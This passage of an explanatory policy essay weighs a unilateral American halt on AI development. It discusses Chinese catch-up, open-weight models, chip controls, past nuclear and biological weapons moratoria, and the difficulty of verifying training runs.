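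After an American halt, the main question would be how quickly Chinese developers caught up. DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag implies that it would overtake the frozen American models within about half a year if it kept up its pace. It might well slow down, though, because followers learn from what the leaders publish, and perhaps from their models' answers. Without new American models, they would have to do more of the expensive exploration themselves.

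Open-weight models would weaken a halt further, because users could keep improving the copies they already had through training that stayed below the limit. If China's developers went on publishing larger models, a market ban could keep American banks and hospitals from using them, because these organisations have a lot to lose, but it would do little to stop an individual with a rented server. A halt would at least prevent the companies it covered from publishing stronger open-weight models.

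Governments could also extend a halt's reach through chip controls, limits on investment in foreign developers and agreements among allies.

The halting country might also persuade others to stop. Other countries could copy its law, as some have copied parts of the AI Act, but a government that believes its rivals will continue has much less reason to copy a halt than a labelling rule. Stopping first shows that a country takes the danger seriously enough to make sacrifices, but it also gives rivals a chance to pull ahead.

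Earlier unilateral halts in weapons programmes had mixed results. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and Soviet tests resumed in 1987. When the Soviet Union stopped again in October 1991, the United States followed within a year, though the end of the Cold War may have mattered more than the Soviet decision. President Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons in 1969, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built a very large programme.

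Instruments abroad could detect most nuclear tests, but foreign governments had no reliable way to see what Soviet biologists were doing. The difficulty of detecting AI training would be somewhere in between. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to be able to check which training runs took place on which hardware, but only if the country hosting the data centre cooperates.
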